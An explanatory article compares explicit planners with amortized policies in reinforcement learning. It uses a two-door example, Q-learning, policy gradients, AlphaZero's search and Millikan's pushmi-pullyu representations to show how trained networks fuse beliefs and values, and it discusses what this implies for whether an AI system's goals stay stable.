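# Amortized policies, explicit planners and the fusion of belief and value

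## Background: two ways to choose an action

Explicit planners and amortized policies are two kinds of system for choosing actions. Each time an explicit planner chooses, it uses a model of the world to predict what each available action would lead to, then ranks the predicted outcomes by a separate score. Most of the computation for an amortized policy happens earlier, during training, which adjusts a neural network to map observations directly to actions. Choosing an action then takes one run of the network. A chess program that searches through sequences of moves is mostly an explicit planner, while a controller that turns a robot's joint angles directly into motor commands is an amortized policy. Many real systems combine the two.

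Explicit planners and amortized policies differ in where they store beliefs and goals. A planner stores them in two separate parts, so an engineer can work on one without touching the other. Training an amortized policy puts both into the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. How well people can recover beliefs and goals from those weights, or change one without changing the other, bears on whether an AI system's goals stay the same as it learns more and reasons for longer.

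### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to food with probability 0.8, and the right door leads to water with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the room behind each door is empty. The agent values food at 5, water at 10 and an empty room at 0.

One agent stores all four numbers. Whenever it reaches the doors, it multiplies each score by its probability, gets 4 for the left and 5 for the right, and goes right. If it learns that the water has become less reliable, it lowers the 0.5 and recalculates, leaving its scores unchanged. If it has just had a drink, it can lower its score for water without changing the probabilities.

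The other agent stores none of these numbers. In training it opened both doors thousands of times, and the training procedure strengthened whichever choice brought more reward, leaving it with a disposition to go right. On an ordinary day the two agents behave the same, except that the second is quicker. When something changes, they can behave differently, because the second agent stores neither the odds of finding water nor how much water is worth to it, and so can't use new information about either without more training.

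### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the setting as a loop in which the agent uses a policy to choose an action based on its internal state, receives an observation back from the environment, and updates its internal state.

A *state* is the situation at a given moment, described in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what happens next. In this example, the state is standing before the doors. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, here left or right. A *world model* represents how the world responds to actions, usually as a table or function that gives P(next state | state, action). The first agent's world model consists only of the 0.8 and the 0.5.

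*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a *policy* as a mapping from each state to the probabilities of selecting each action. If all the probability is on one action, the policy is deterministic. Both agents at the doors have the same policy in this sense. The definition does not specify whether a calculation or a stored disposition produces the action. An *amortized* policy is a stored disposition.

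*Reward* is the score for a single step, while a *value function* measures performance over time. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from there onwards. Researchers write V for the value of a state and Q for the value of taking a particular action in a state. Both depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards. The state of standing before the doors has a value of 4 for an agent that always goes left and 5 for one that always goes right. For longer tasks, most methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

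An agent's *values*, in the plural, are whatever it ranks outcomes by. The scores 5 and 10 are values in this sense, while the 4 and the 5 that come out of the sum are entries in a value function, which already combine the scores with the odds. Both terms are standard, though confusingly similar.

A reward is not always the same as the agent's values. In Murphy's formal definition of a decision problem, the environment sends the reward, but in Murphy's picture of a whole agent, the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its state with an internal goal. A planner contains its reward function and uses it to choose actions. For a trained policy, the reward may have existed only in the training set-up, as the signal that adjusted the weights. In that case, it takes empirical work to find out whether the finished network ranks outcomes at all and, if so, by what criteria.

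*Belief* means both the world model and the agent's estimate of its current state. The estimate matters because observations are often ambiguous. Murphy notes that a camera image of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Ideally, the agent maintains a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state given everything the agent has seen and done. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as new observations arrive. Computing them exactly is infeasible in most realistic problems, so practical agents approximate them.

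*Model-based* methods learn or act with a world model built in as a separate part, and *model-free* methods do without one. This distinction is close to the one between planners and amortized policies, but they differ in the common case where an agent trains with a world model, even an excellent one, and then acts without consulting it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent consults a world model to choose its present action, from background planning, in which it consults the model during training to improve a policy or value function.

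### Where "amortized" comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread it over time, as a firm does with the price of a machine over the years it runs. The computational sense of the word developed in work on Bayesian inference, which means reasoning from observations back to their probable causes. Such inference is slow, yet people recognize a word or a face in a few hundred milliseconds. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, proposed that people and robots face many similar inference problems and can therefore do part of the work ahead of time. In their brightness example, the light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the illumination and on how reflective the surface is, so a causal model runs from those two quantities to the observation. Their algorithm uses samples to learn the reverse mapping, so it can quickly propose a likely explanation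 for a new observation. A slower sampling procedure then accepts or rejects the proposal. Large proposals from the learned mapping did worse than ordinary sampling after little training, but sped it up after more.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for the same reuse of past computation in people. They contrast it with memoryless algorithms, which do as much work on a question the second time as the first. Their example is a blotchy black-and-white picture of a dalmatian, which most viewers struggle to make out at first but recognize immediately once they have seen the dog. In their first experiment, 146 subjects judged which officers in a military hierarchy would take an enemy's bribe. One hard question contained an easier one as a sub-step. Among subjects who met the easier question first, answers to the hard one correlated with what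 their earlier answer implied (0.28), while among those who met it afterwards there was no reliable correlation (−0.11). The effect is modest, but a second experiment pointed the same way, with subjects answering faster when they had a partial result to reuse.

These studies amortize only beliefs, such as whether the blotches are a dalmatian, which don't depend on anyone's preferences. A policy amortizes a decision, which depends on preferences as well as facts, so the network stores their combined result. Both kinds of amortization save computation in the same way, but only the second fuses beliefs and values.

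### The two problems in symbols

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives a general form that fits both kinds of agent. Let x be the input, whatever the agent can observe; let a be an action; and let U(a; x) be how good that action is for that input, which at the doors means 4 for left and 5 for right. (Amos writes costs to minimize, and turning the sign round gives scores to maximize.) A direct optimizer solves

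a*(x) = arg max over a of U(a; x)

afresh for each x it meets. "Arg max" means the action at which U is largest, as opposed to the size of U there. An amortized optimizer has a network π(x; θ) with weights θ, and training looks for

θ* = arg max over θ of E[ U(π(x; θ); x) ], with x drawn from p(x),

where E is an average over the inputs that turn up in training, with frequencies p(x). The search is now over weights, and it happens once. Afterwards the agent computes π(x; θ*) and acts.

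A network trained to do well on average can choose differently from a direct optimizer in rare situations. Suppose a building has many two-door rooms, each with its own odds, and the agent can tell them apart only by the colour of the walls. If 99 rooms in 100 are blue, a network that always chooses correctly in blue rooms and wrongly in red ones loses very little on average, so training does little to correct it. A direct optimizer with accurate odds for the red rooms doesn't have this weakness, but it has to run a search every time it chooses a door.

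There is a second way to train the network, if somebody has already worked out the best actions:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ ‖a*(x) − π(x; θ)‖² ].

Here the network learns to copy known solutions. The squared distance suits continuous actions such as motor torques; for a choice between doors, one would count mismatches instead. In control problems, learning a policy from an expert's recorded choices in this way is called behavioural cloning. Amos points out that two errors of equal distance get the same penalty even when one is far worse according to U.

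Amos calls a network *fully amortized* if it has no access to U after training, and *semi-amortized* if it still uses U, typically to refine a first guess in several steps. The appeal of full amortization is speed. In one demonstration, a trained network that models images of handwritten digits solved a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

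Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, classified the field's standard algorithms by this distinction. The methods they call iterative, which optimize separately for each input, were mostly model-based planners, and the amortized ones were mostly model-free learners. The match is imperfect, since some methods from control theory fit a new local policy to each state at run time. Their survey found no examples of amortized plans, in which a network maps a state to a whole sequence of actions in a single step, and which they compare to the fixed action patterns of animals.

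Beren Millidge, the first author of that paper, later brought the contrast into debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In an essay, he calls the two approaches *direct* and *amortized* optimization. He argues that they need different safety work because a powerful direct optimizer's behavior depends almost entirely on the reward function, while an amortized optimizer's also depends on the training data. Readers found mistakes in the essay's formulas, including an arg max in front of a loss, which training should minimize. The formulas above follow Amos and avoid this problem.

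An agent can choose actions by direct optimization without keeping beliefs and values separate, because U in the first formula need not consist of a world model and a reward function. Amos describes methods that search at run time for the action with the highest Q, where Q may be a learned network. These methods optimize directly, but over a score that already combines probabilities and preferences. An explicit planner needs a run-time search as well as a separate world model and reward function.

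### Decodable, used, separable

The claim that an agent "has" a belief or a goal can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Information is *decodable* if an observer can recover it from the agent's behaviour or from its activations, the intermediate numbers inside a running network. This is a weak property. Someone who knows the odds behind the doors, sees the agent go right and assumes that it chooses well can deduce that water is worth at least 1.6 times as much to it as food. The same deduction works for the second agent, even though that agent contains no score for water. Similarly, the colour of the walls may be easy to decode from the activations of a network that goes right whatever the colour.

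To show that the agent *uses* the information, one has to intervene on it. If overwriting the agent's internal representation of the wall colour changes which door it picks, then the agent was using the colour to choose.

An agent's beliefs and values are *separable* if either can change without altering the other and its behaviour adjusts accordingly. A third agent stores just two numbers, 4 for left and 5 for right, and takes the larger. Lowering the 5 to 3 makes it go left, so it does use that number. But the edit corresponds equally well to water becoming rarer or less wanted, and no edit to this agent could correspond to only one of these changes.

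The distinction matters when a system can think for longer. Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, with their weights unchanged. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training models to give short answers, calls such computation "un-amortized inference", though a footnote limits the comparison to an analogy. If the analogy held completely, longer thinking would not change goals. After an hour of thinking, a planner at the doors might lower its estimated probability of water from 0.5 to 0.3 and switch to the left door, but its score for water would still be 10.

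If a model's beliefs and values share the same weights, nothing guarantees that its goals stay fixed while it reasons. Fixing the weights does not help much, because the text the model has written so far is part of its input and could shift its goals as easily as its beliefs. Mentioning the same goal throughout the reasoning does not help much either, since the goal is then decodable but may not steer the choice. The model's goals may still stay fixed. But if it thinks for an hour and then picks the other door, we cannot tell from the choice alone whether it learned something about the water or stopped wanting it.

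## How a planner computes an action from separate beliefs and values

The agent that stores all four numbers at the doors follows the expected-utility rule. For each action a, it computes

EU(a) = Σ over outcomes o of P(o | a) · u(o)

and takes the action with the largest total. The probability P(o | a) of getting outcome o after action a is one of the agent's beliefs. The utility u(o), its score for that outcome, is one of its values. At the doors, this gives the same totals as before: 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the left and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the right.

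Suppose the agent has just had a drink, and its score for water falls from 10 to 6. The right door's expected score drops to 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the agent goes left. Suppose instead that water still scores 10, but the agent learns that the chance of finding any is only 0.3. The right door's expected score is again 3, so the agent goes left. In each case, changing one number changes the choice, and the agent doesn't have to relearn which door to take.

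The two edits have the same effect with these two doors, but they can lead to different choices when another door is added. If a third door has water behind it with probability 0.6, the agent that wants water less gives that door a score of 3.6 and still goes left. The agent that has only lost confidence in the right-hand door scores the third door 6 and chooses it. An agent that had stored only the totals, 4 and 3, could not calculate a score for the third door.

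### Choices that lead to further choices

Over many steps, the quantity to maximize is the expected sum of rewards, which Murphy treats as an instance of the same principle of maximum expected utility. Adding up every possible future would be hopeless in most problems, but the Bellman equation breaks the sum into one step and a remainder:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ]

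Here s is the present state, s′ a possible next state, R the reward for that transition and γ the discount factor. V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that chooses optimally from there on. The best action is whichever achieves the maximum.

Suppose that whenever the left room has no food, it has a back exit to a pond where the agent is certain to find water. With γ = 0.9, going left is now worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.8, which is more than the 5 for going right. The agent goes left, even though the odds at the doors and the scores have not changed.

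Murphy usually writes the reward as R(s, a), which is an average over next states. For the left door, R(s, a) is 4, which already includes the 0.8 probability. Beliefs and values stay separate only if the reward is specified for each outcome, as in R(s, a, s′).

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same division for an agent that has to do many tasks in many environments. The transition probabilities depend on the environment, such as a particular home or office, and the reward depends on the task. A planner can therefore use one model of a kitchen both to cook and to clean. Murphy gives this as the advantage of planning at decision time, since an engineer can train the world model on data that contain no rewards and then use it to pursue any reward function. The drawback is speed, because in a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, looking six moves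 ahead means examining 729 million sequences.

### AlphaZero's search

Monte Carlo tree search makes this manageable by simulating a limited number of lines of play, most of them through promising moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that uses this search. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It then played a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, without losing a game.

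AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p(a | s), and a number v that estimates how the game will end. The search uses both. During training, the search ran 800 simulations for every move AlphaZero played, and each simulation followed the same steps.

A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting from the position on the board, the search repeatedly follows the move with the largest

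Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move so far, N(s, a) is their number, N(s) is the total for the position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and a position has had nine visits. The first move, with eight visits, Q = 0.2 and p = 0.6, scores 0.4. The second, with one visit, Q = 0.1 and p = 0.4, scores 0.7. The search tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because that move has been visited only once. The list of legal moves is the only pure belief used here, since Q and p both already combine beliefs with values.

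When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, which is the *expansion* step. The rules determine the board after each move, so they serve as the world model. In chess this model is exact, with one possible next position per move. (MuZero, a later program, has to learn its model.) The rules do not predict what the opponent will play, so, as Murphy explains, the program models the opponent with its own policy, with the roles reversed.

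The next step is *evaluation*. If the game is over in the new position, the search scores it by the rules, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These three numbers are the planner's values. Silver and colleagues list them with the rest of the rules, but an engineer could swap +1 and −1 without changing how the pieces move, and the same search would then favor moves that get it checkmated. If the game is not over, the search uses the network's v as the score.

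The search then *backs up* the result, x, through every move that led to the position, reversing its sign at the opponent's turns:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + [ x − Q(s, a) ] / N(s, a).

A move's Q is the running average of its simulation results. If the first four simulations averaged 0.2 and the fifth returns −0.3, Q falls to 0.1. The backup step does the same job as the sum in the expected-utility rule, using the number of visits to each line in place of its probability. It adds no beliefs or values.

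After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits if it is in a match. In training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which adds variety, and the network learns to imitate those proportions. Once the opponent has replied, the search starts again from the new position.

### Where even this planner mixes the two

The network's v is a value function, so it already combines the probabilities of outcomes with their scores. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, v equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A v of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing.

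Suppose a player needs a win to take a tournament, so an engineer lowers the score of a draw to −1. The certain draw should now be worth −1 and the even gamble should still be worth 0, but the network still returns 0 for both because it never stored the probability of a draw separately. The search uses the new score when it reaches the end of the game, but when it stops earlier it uses the network's estimate, which is based on the old score. If a quarter of the simulations through a move end in finished games, the other three-quarters of the values averaged into that move's Q still count a draw as 0. Such a program would probably adapt well in a simple endgame and barely at all in the opening.

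The move probabilities also reflect the old scoring, since they come from training on searches that used it. They matter less as the search goes on, because the bonus that p gives a move shrinks as that move's visits accumulate. Errors in v are harder to remove, because extra simulations do so only by searching past the estimated positions to finished games.

Silver and colleagues had to make a similar edit when they moved from Go to chess. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which was enough under the assumption that Go has no draws. Chess games can be drawn, so they changed the network in AlphaZero, the successor program, to predict the expected outcome.

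Splitting the network in two would not separate beliefs from values. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to select the next move and another to predict the winner (DeepMind, 2017), but both networks depend on how moves change the game and on what counts as winning.

The program's treatment of the opponent also mixes beliefs and values. If the engineer changes the draw score to −1 for one side, and the search simply reverses the sign for the other, it will predict that the opponent will gladly accept a draw. Editing the program's values has therefore changed its belief about the opponent, and the new belief may be false, because the real opponent may also need to win.

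### Thinking for longer

More computation changes an ideal planner's estimates of expected utility but not the utilities themselves. If EUₖ(a) is the estimate for action a after k units of computation, the planner chooses the action with the largest EUₖ(a), so its choice can change as k grows. The utility u(o) doesn't depend on k because it is an input that the calculation doesn't change.

Value iteration, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation, updates the estimate of V but leaves P and R unchanged. It starts from any guess V₀ and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side of the equation to get the next one. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the largest error is under 1 per cent of its original size after 44 passes, however bad the first guess was.

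An observer could still think the planner's goals had changed. After 100 simulations, a chess program may favour a line that wins the opponent's queen. After 10,000, it may find that the line lets the opponent deliver checkmate four moves later, and switch to a quiet pawn move. Winning the queen was only a means to a good result, and the program's estimate of that result changed. It ranked wins above draws and draws above losses throughout. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's playing strength rose with thinking time, and rose more steeply than that of Stockfish or of Elmo, a leading shogi program. This fits the idea that extra time produces better estimates of the same quantity.

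New evidence works the same way as extra computation. For a planner that cannot see the whole state, Zhu writes the update of its belief state after an observation o as

P(state | history, o) ∝ P(o | state) · P(state | history),

where the history includes the agent's latest action. No reward appears anywhere in it, so an agent that follows this rule can't come to believe that there is water behind a door because it is thirsty.

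The separation principle in control engineering is a result of this kind for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The best controller multiplies its estimate of the state by a fixed set of gains, and engineers can design the estimator without knowing the costs. But the gains depend on both the dynamics and the costs, so a heavier vehicle or a higher price of fuel can change them. The principle therefore separates only the estimate of the present state from values, not the whole world model.

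### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the utility function stays fixed, the world model can express what the function refers to, and the search doesn't exploit errors in the function or the model.

A system can store beliefs and values separately and still lack a fixed utility function. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent with a world model and a value function in separate data structures. The agent can't look up the reward for an imagined outcome, so it has to learn what to expect from the rewards it has received, using a simple rule that adjusts its value function after each surprise. The learned values may be inconsistent, so that the same plan scores highly when the agent thinks about it in one way and poorly when it thinks about it in another. The agent may notice such a mismatch while imagining a future and revise its stored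 values to remove it. Whether this changes the agent's goals depends on how they are defined. If they are the external reward function, the agent has only improved an estimate. The essay instead identifies them with the learned values, because those drive the agent's plans, and under that definition thinking can change the agent's goals.

The essay also points out that an agent's desires have to be defined in terms of concepts in its world model. This causes a problem when the model improves. Suppose the agent at the doors scores "water" at 10 and then learns to tell fresh water from salt water. Its utility function has no entry for either. It could give both a 10, or only the fresh water, and the old scores and new facts don't determine which. The agent has to extend its values to keep making choices, even though nobody has edited them and it has made no mistake. Chess programs avoid this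 problem because the rules fix what counts as a win.

Errors in a planner's estimates can make longer thinking harmful even when they leave the utility function unchanged. A search looks for the plan with the highest estimate, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimated it. Suppose every plan is worth 5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans will appear to be worth about 6.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 8.2. If a few plans are disastrous and the model is especially unreliable about those, a wider search is more likely to find and choose one. Murphy warns of this problem with learned models, whose predictions can be unreliable in states for which nobody has collected data.

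The way a search combines its estimates also matters. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero averages them, which lets many of the network's errors cancel out, whereas conventional chess programs use minimax, which assumes the best move for each side and so carries the largest errors up to the root. Averaging helps most when errors are unrelated, and much less when the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction. An opponent can look for such families, and Murphy cites work in which people used this kind of attack to beat superhuman Go programs.

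## How model-free training compiles beliefs and values into one function

A planner needs the probability and the value of each outcome before it can multiply them. Model-free methods learn the product directly from experience, so the agent never has to estimate either factor.

### Q-learning

The standard example is Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action by trying it. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that under certain conditions the method finds the best action in every state without the agent building a model of its environment.

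The method follows from the Bellman equation, rewritten for actions. The value of a state is the largest Q* available there, so the equation becomes

Q*(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over b of Q*(s′, b) ].

A planner works out this sum from its own P and R. A Q-learner has neither, but it can take the action and see which next state s′ and reward r follow. Each next state turns up with probability P(s′ | s, a), so the quantity in square brackets, averaged over many tries, equals the whole sum. The learner therefore keeps one number for each state and action, and after every try it moves that number a fraction α of the way towards the latest sample:

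Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ].

This formula includes the reward, r, but not the probabilities, which affect the result only through how often each next state comes up. After the update, the learner discards r and s′ and keeps the adjusted number.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the entry for the left door is 4. Finding food, worth 5, raises the entry to 4.1, and finding an empty room lowers it to 3.6. The drop is four times as large as the rise, but food turns up four times as often as an empty room, so on average the entry stays at 4.

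The proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that α shrinks at a suitable rate, and that the agent has a separate table entry for each state and action. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the agent stores the values differently, as it does when it uses a neural network that shares weights between states.

A table of Q-values holds far fewer numbers than a world model and a reward function. With 1,000 states and four actions, the world model has 4 million transition probabilities and the reward function has up to 4 million rewards, but the table has only 4,000 Q-values. Many combinations of world and reward function must therefore produce the same table.

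In their proof, Watkins and Dayan treat each step of experience as a card that records the state, the action, the next state and the reward. Ordinary Q-learning uses each card once and throws it away, which is when the information is lost. Watkins and Dayan point out that an agent that kept its cards and reused them endlessly would reach the same answer as a planner that estimated its world model from that experience. The cards also keep facts and rewards separate, so an engineer could replace the reward on every card that mentions water and run through the deck again, which can't be done with only the finished table.

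### Two agents with the same table

Agent A believes the right door leads to water with probability 0.5, and scores water at 10. Agent B is certain the right door leads to water, and scores water at 5. They agree about the left door. If both are planners, they calculate an expected value of 4 for the left door and 5 for the right, so both go right.

If we replace each planner with a Q-learner trained in the world that planner believed in, with rewards equal to the planner's scores, both Q-tables settle at 4 and 5.

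Someone then tells both agents that the probability of water is 0.6. This raises the value of the right door for A to 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for the left, so A should stay with the right. It lowers the value of the right door for B to 0.6 × 5 = 3, so B should switch to the left. The two planners would choose correctly immediately. The two Q-learners have identical tables, so any rule for combining the table with the number 0.6 must give them the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

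The table contains neither the probability p nor the score u, and its entry of 5 fits every pair for which p × u = 5. An agent should switch to the left on hearing the news if its score for water is below about 6.7, or equivalently if its old probability was above 0.75.

A different message would work for both agents. If they are told that water is now 40 per cent less likely than before, each can multiply its 5 by 0.6, get 3 and correctly go left. But this works only if there is just one prize behind the door. In the version with a back exit to a pond, the left door's 5.8 consists of 4 from the food and 1.8 from the pond, and the table stores only the total. If the pond is now half as likely to have water, the agent should subtract 0.9, but it can't work that out from the total.

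A Q-learner can still adapt by trying the door again. With α at 0.1 and water now at 0.6, B's entry for the right door falls on average from 5 towards 3, dropping below 4 after about seven visits, and B goes to the worse door on each of those visits. In a longer task, the correction also has to spread back through the table one state at a time before it affects earlier choices.

### From Q-values to a bare choice

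A Q-learner still compares stored estimates of each action's value when it acts. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, so the trained agent doesn't need those estimates to act.

Let π(a | s; θ) be the probability that a network with weights θ takes action a in state s. An episode is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is

P(episode; θ) = P(s₀) · Π over t of π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

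Training tries to raise J(θ), the average over episodes of the total reward G. The gradient of J, written ∇J, gives the direction in which to change the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E[ G · ∇ log P(episode; θ) ] = E[ G · Σ over t of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The world's probabilities don't depend on the network's weights, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. The agent can therefore play an episode, add up the reward, and make each action it took more likely in proportion to the total, without estimating P. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) calls rules of this kind REINFORCE and suggests that "non-model-based" might describe them better than the "simple" in its title.

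The same gradient has another form, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved to hold in general:

∇J = Σ over s of d(s) · Σ over a of ∇π(a | s; θ) · Q(s, a).

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s. The reward affects the gradient only through Q, while the world's responses also affect it through d, which determines how much each state counts in training. So a policy gradient, like Q-learning, uses the probabilities of outcomes and their rewards only after they have been combined.

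For the doors, one weight w is enough. Let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) be the probability of going right. REINFORCE adds α · r · (1 − p) to w after a trip to the right and subtracts α · r · p after a trip to the left. With average rewards of 5 and 4, the average change is

α · p · (1 − p) · (5 − 4).

This is the same in A's world and B's, and it stays the same if every trip earns an extra 100, because only the difference between the doors matters. Sutton and colleagues prove that, in any problem, adding the same amount to all the Q-values in a state leaves the gradient unchanged. It can, however, make estimates of the gradient much noisier.

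The size of the difference can't be recovered from the trained policy either. As long as the right door is better, w keeps rising and p approaches 1. If the difference were 0.1 instead of 1, the policy would still reach 99 per cent, but it would take about ten times as many trips, assuming steps small enough for luck to average out. A policy that goes right 99 per cent of the time could therefore have come from a large difference and a short training run, or a small difference and a long one.

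If someone gives a Q-learner a new value of 5.5 for the left door, it can overwrite its stored value of 4 and go left. The policy has no value to overwrite because it stores only the choice.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, caution against calling such methods free of value functions. The total reward that follows an action is a one-sample estimate of its Q-value, so the agent needs values to learn, even though it doesn't keep them between episodes. The immediate reward is enough only in one-step problems like the original doors. With the pond added, the right door has the higher immediate reward (5 versus 4), but the left has the higher total reward (5.8 versus 5). A policy trained on total rewards will go left because of the pond, although it may contain no representation of a pond.

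Discarding the margin can also make learning easier because, as Fox and Loewenstein note, finding out which action is better often takes much less work than finding out how much better it is. Millidge writes in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* that both methods use reward functions only as a source of updates.

### Pushmi-pullyu representations

The philosopher Ruth Millikan described mental states that combine the jobs of belief and desire well before anyone applied the idea to trained networks. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the bag is wrong if it is a shopping list, but the list is wrong if it is an inventory of what someone has bought. A shopping list is *directive*, as desires are, and an inventory is *descriptive*, as beliefs are. Millikan proposes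 that some representations are both at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, so it is directive. It helps them only if food is there, so it is also descriptive. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to movement, without the chicks forming a belief about the food, recalling a desire to eat and then drawing a conclusion. She regards such representations as more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them by practical inference, the step from a fact and a goal to an action.

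A representation can look like a pure belief and still be of this kind. Millikan cites evidence that a bee watching another bee's dance marks the nectar's position on a map in its head. She argues that if the bee only ever uses such marks to fly to the nectar, the mark itself is a pushmi-pullyu representation. On her account, an observer who decodes a map from an animal or a network still has to find out how the animal or network uses it.

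Q-values both describe expected reward and guide action. If the entry for the right door is 5 and trips there bring in 3 on average, the entry is wrong and the update corrects it, as one would correct an inventory. The same entry also helps to send the agent right. The agent chooses by picking the larger of two numbers. This is not practical inference in Millikan's sense, because neither number represents a fact or a goal separately.

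But a single Q-value doesn't direct action by itself. The agent goes right only because 5 is higher than the other entry, 4, so the whole row of entries for a state is the better candidate. The hen's call describes a plain fact, where food is, but the row describes how much reward each door brings, which depends partly on what the training rewarded. The same row is accurate in A's world and in B's, although the facts about the water differ.

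With those qualifications, a row of Q-values fits Millikan's description well. She considers the ability to store information with no immediate use more advanced than the use of simple pushmi-pullyu representations, and a Q-learner lacks that ability. For example, it has no variable in which to store the information that the probability of water is 0.6.

Some philosophers object that Millikan's general theory of content makes every representation, including ordinary beliefs, both descriptive and directive. If they are right, calling a Q-value both descriptive and directive doesn't distinguish it from a planner's probability. The two would still differ in practice, because a planner can combine its probability of 0.5 with any set of scores, while a Q-learner's value of 5 already incorporates one set.

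### Learning to copy a planner

A network can also acquire a fused policy from a teacher whose beliefs and values are separate. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applied one such method, *expert iteration*, to the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate the moves that a tree search, the expert, selects. The improved network then guides the search, as in AlphaZero, which makes the search stronger, and the network learns from it again. Ordinary imitation learning needs an expert that is already good, but in expert iteration the expert improves along with the apprentice.

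*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why search and networks complement each other. A search can find a strong move in one position, but it learns nothing that carries over to others, while a network can generalize. The paper describes AlphaZero's training in the same terms.

Let m(a | s) be the share of simulations that the search gives to move a. A standard way to train the network's move probabilities p(a | s; θ) towards it is to minimize

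−Σ over a of m(a | s) · log p(a | s; θ).

Neither the world model nor the reward function appears in this expression. Both have shaped m, but the network receives only the result. If planners A and B each train a network on the door they choose, both networks receive the same target, "go right", and learn the same policy, without the planners' separation of world model and reward function.

An engineer who still has the planner is better off than one who has only the network. If the scoring of draws changes, the engineer can edit the planner, generate new games and train the network on them, much as a programmer edits source code and recompiles it. This requires another training run, during which the old network's estimates can still mislead the search.

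Values can pass through several systems in this way. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the evaluation network in the chess engine Stockfish 16 learned from an earlier version's value estimates, which relied on human rules of thumb. Someone could have changed one of those rules by hand in the old program, but the network's weights contain the combined effect of all the rules.

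### Why training favours the fused design

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal. In another essay, Millidge distinguishes the design-time version, that engineers can build an agent for any goal, from the run-time version, that an agent already in operation can switch from any goal to any other. He focuses on the run-time version and argues that such switching takes a lot of computation.

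A planner has both properties, but Q-learning has only the first. With Q-learning, engineers can make an agent that seeks food instead of water by changing the reward and training again, but not by changing a number in the water-seeker, whose policy may be very bad at finding food.

Much of Millidge's case concerns the computation needed to search at every step, since an agent with a single job gains little from the resulting flexibility. Keeping beliefs separate from values also requires information that the present goal doesn't need. An agent whose training never rewarded food has no reason to register whether a room smells of it. If food later becomes valuable, the fused policy isn't the only problem. The agent never learned the relevant facts, so no one can recover them from its weights. Finally, an agent that must be ready for any goal can't rely on shortcuts that work for only one.

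Millikan similarly expects that separate beliefs and desires evolved later than representations that do both jobs, and that these combined representations survive wherever they work at least as well as separate ones.

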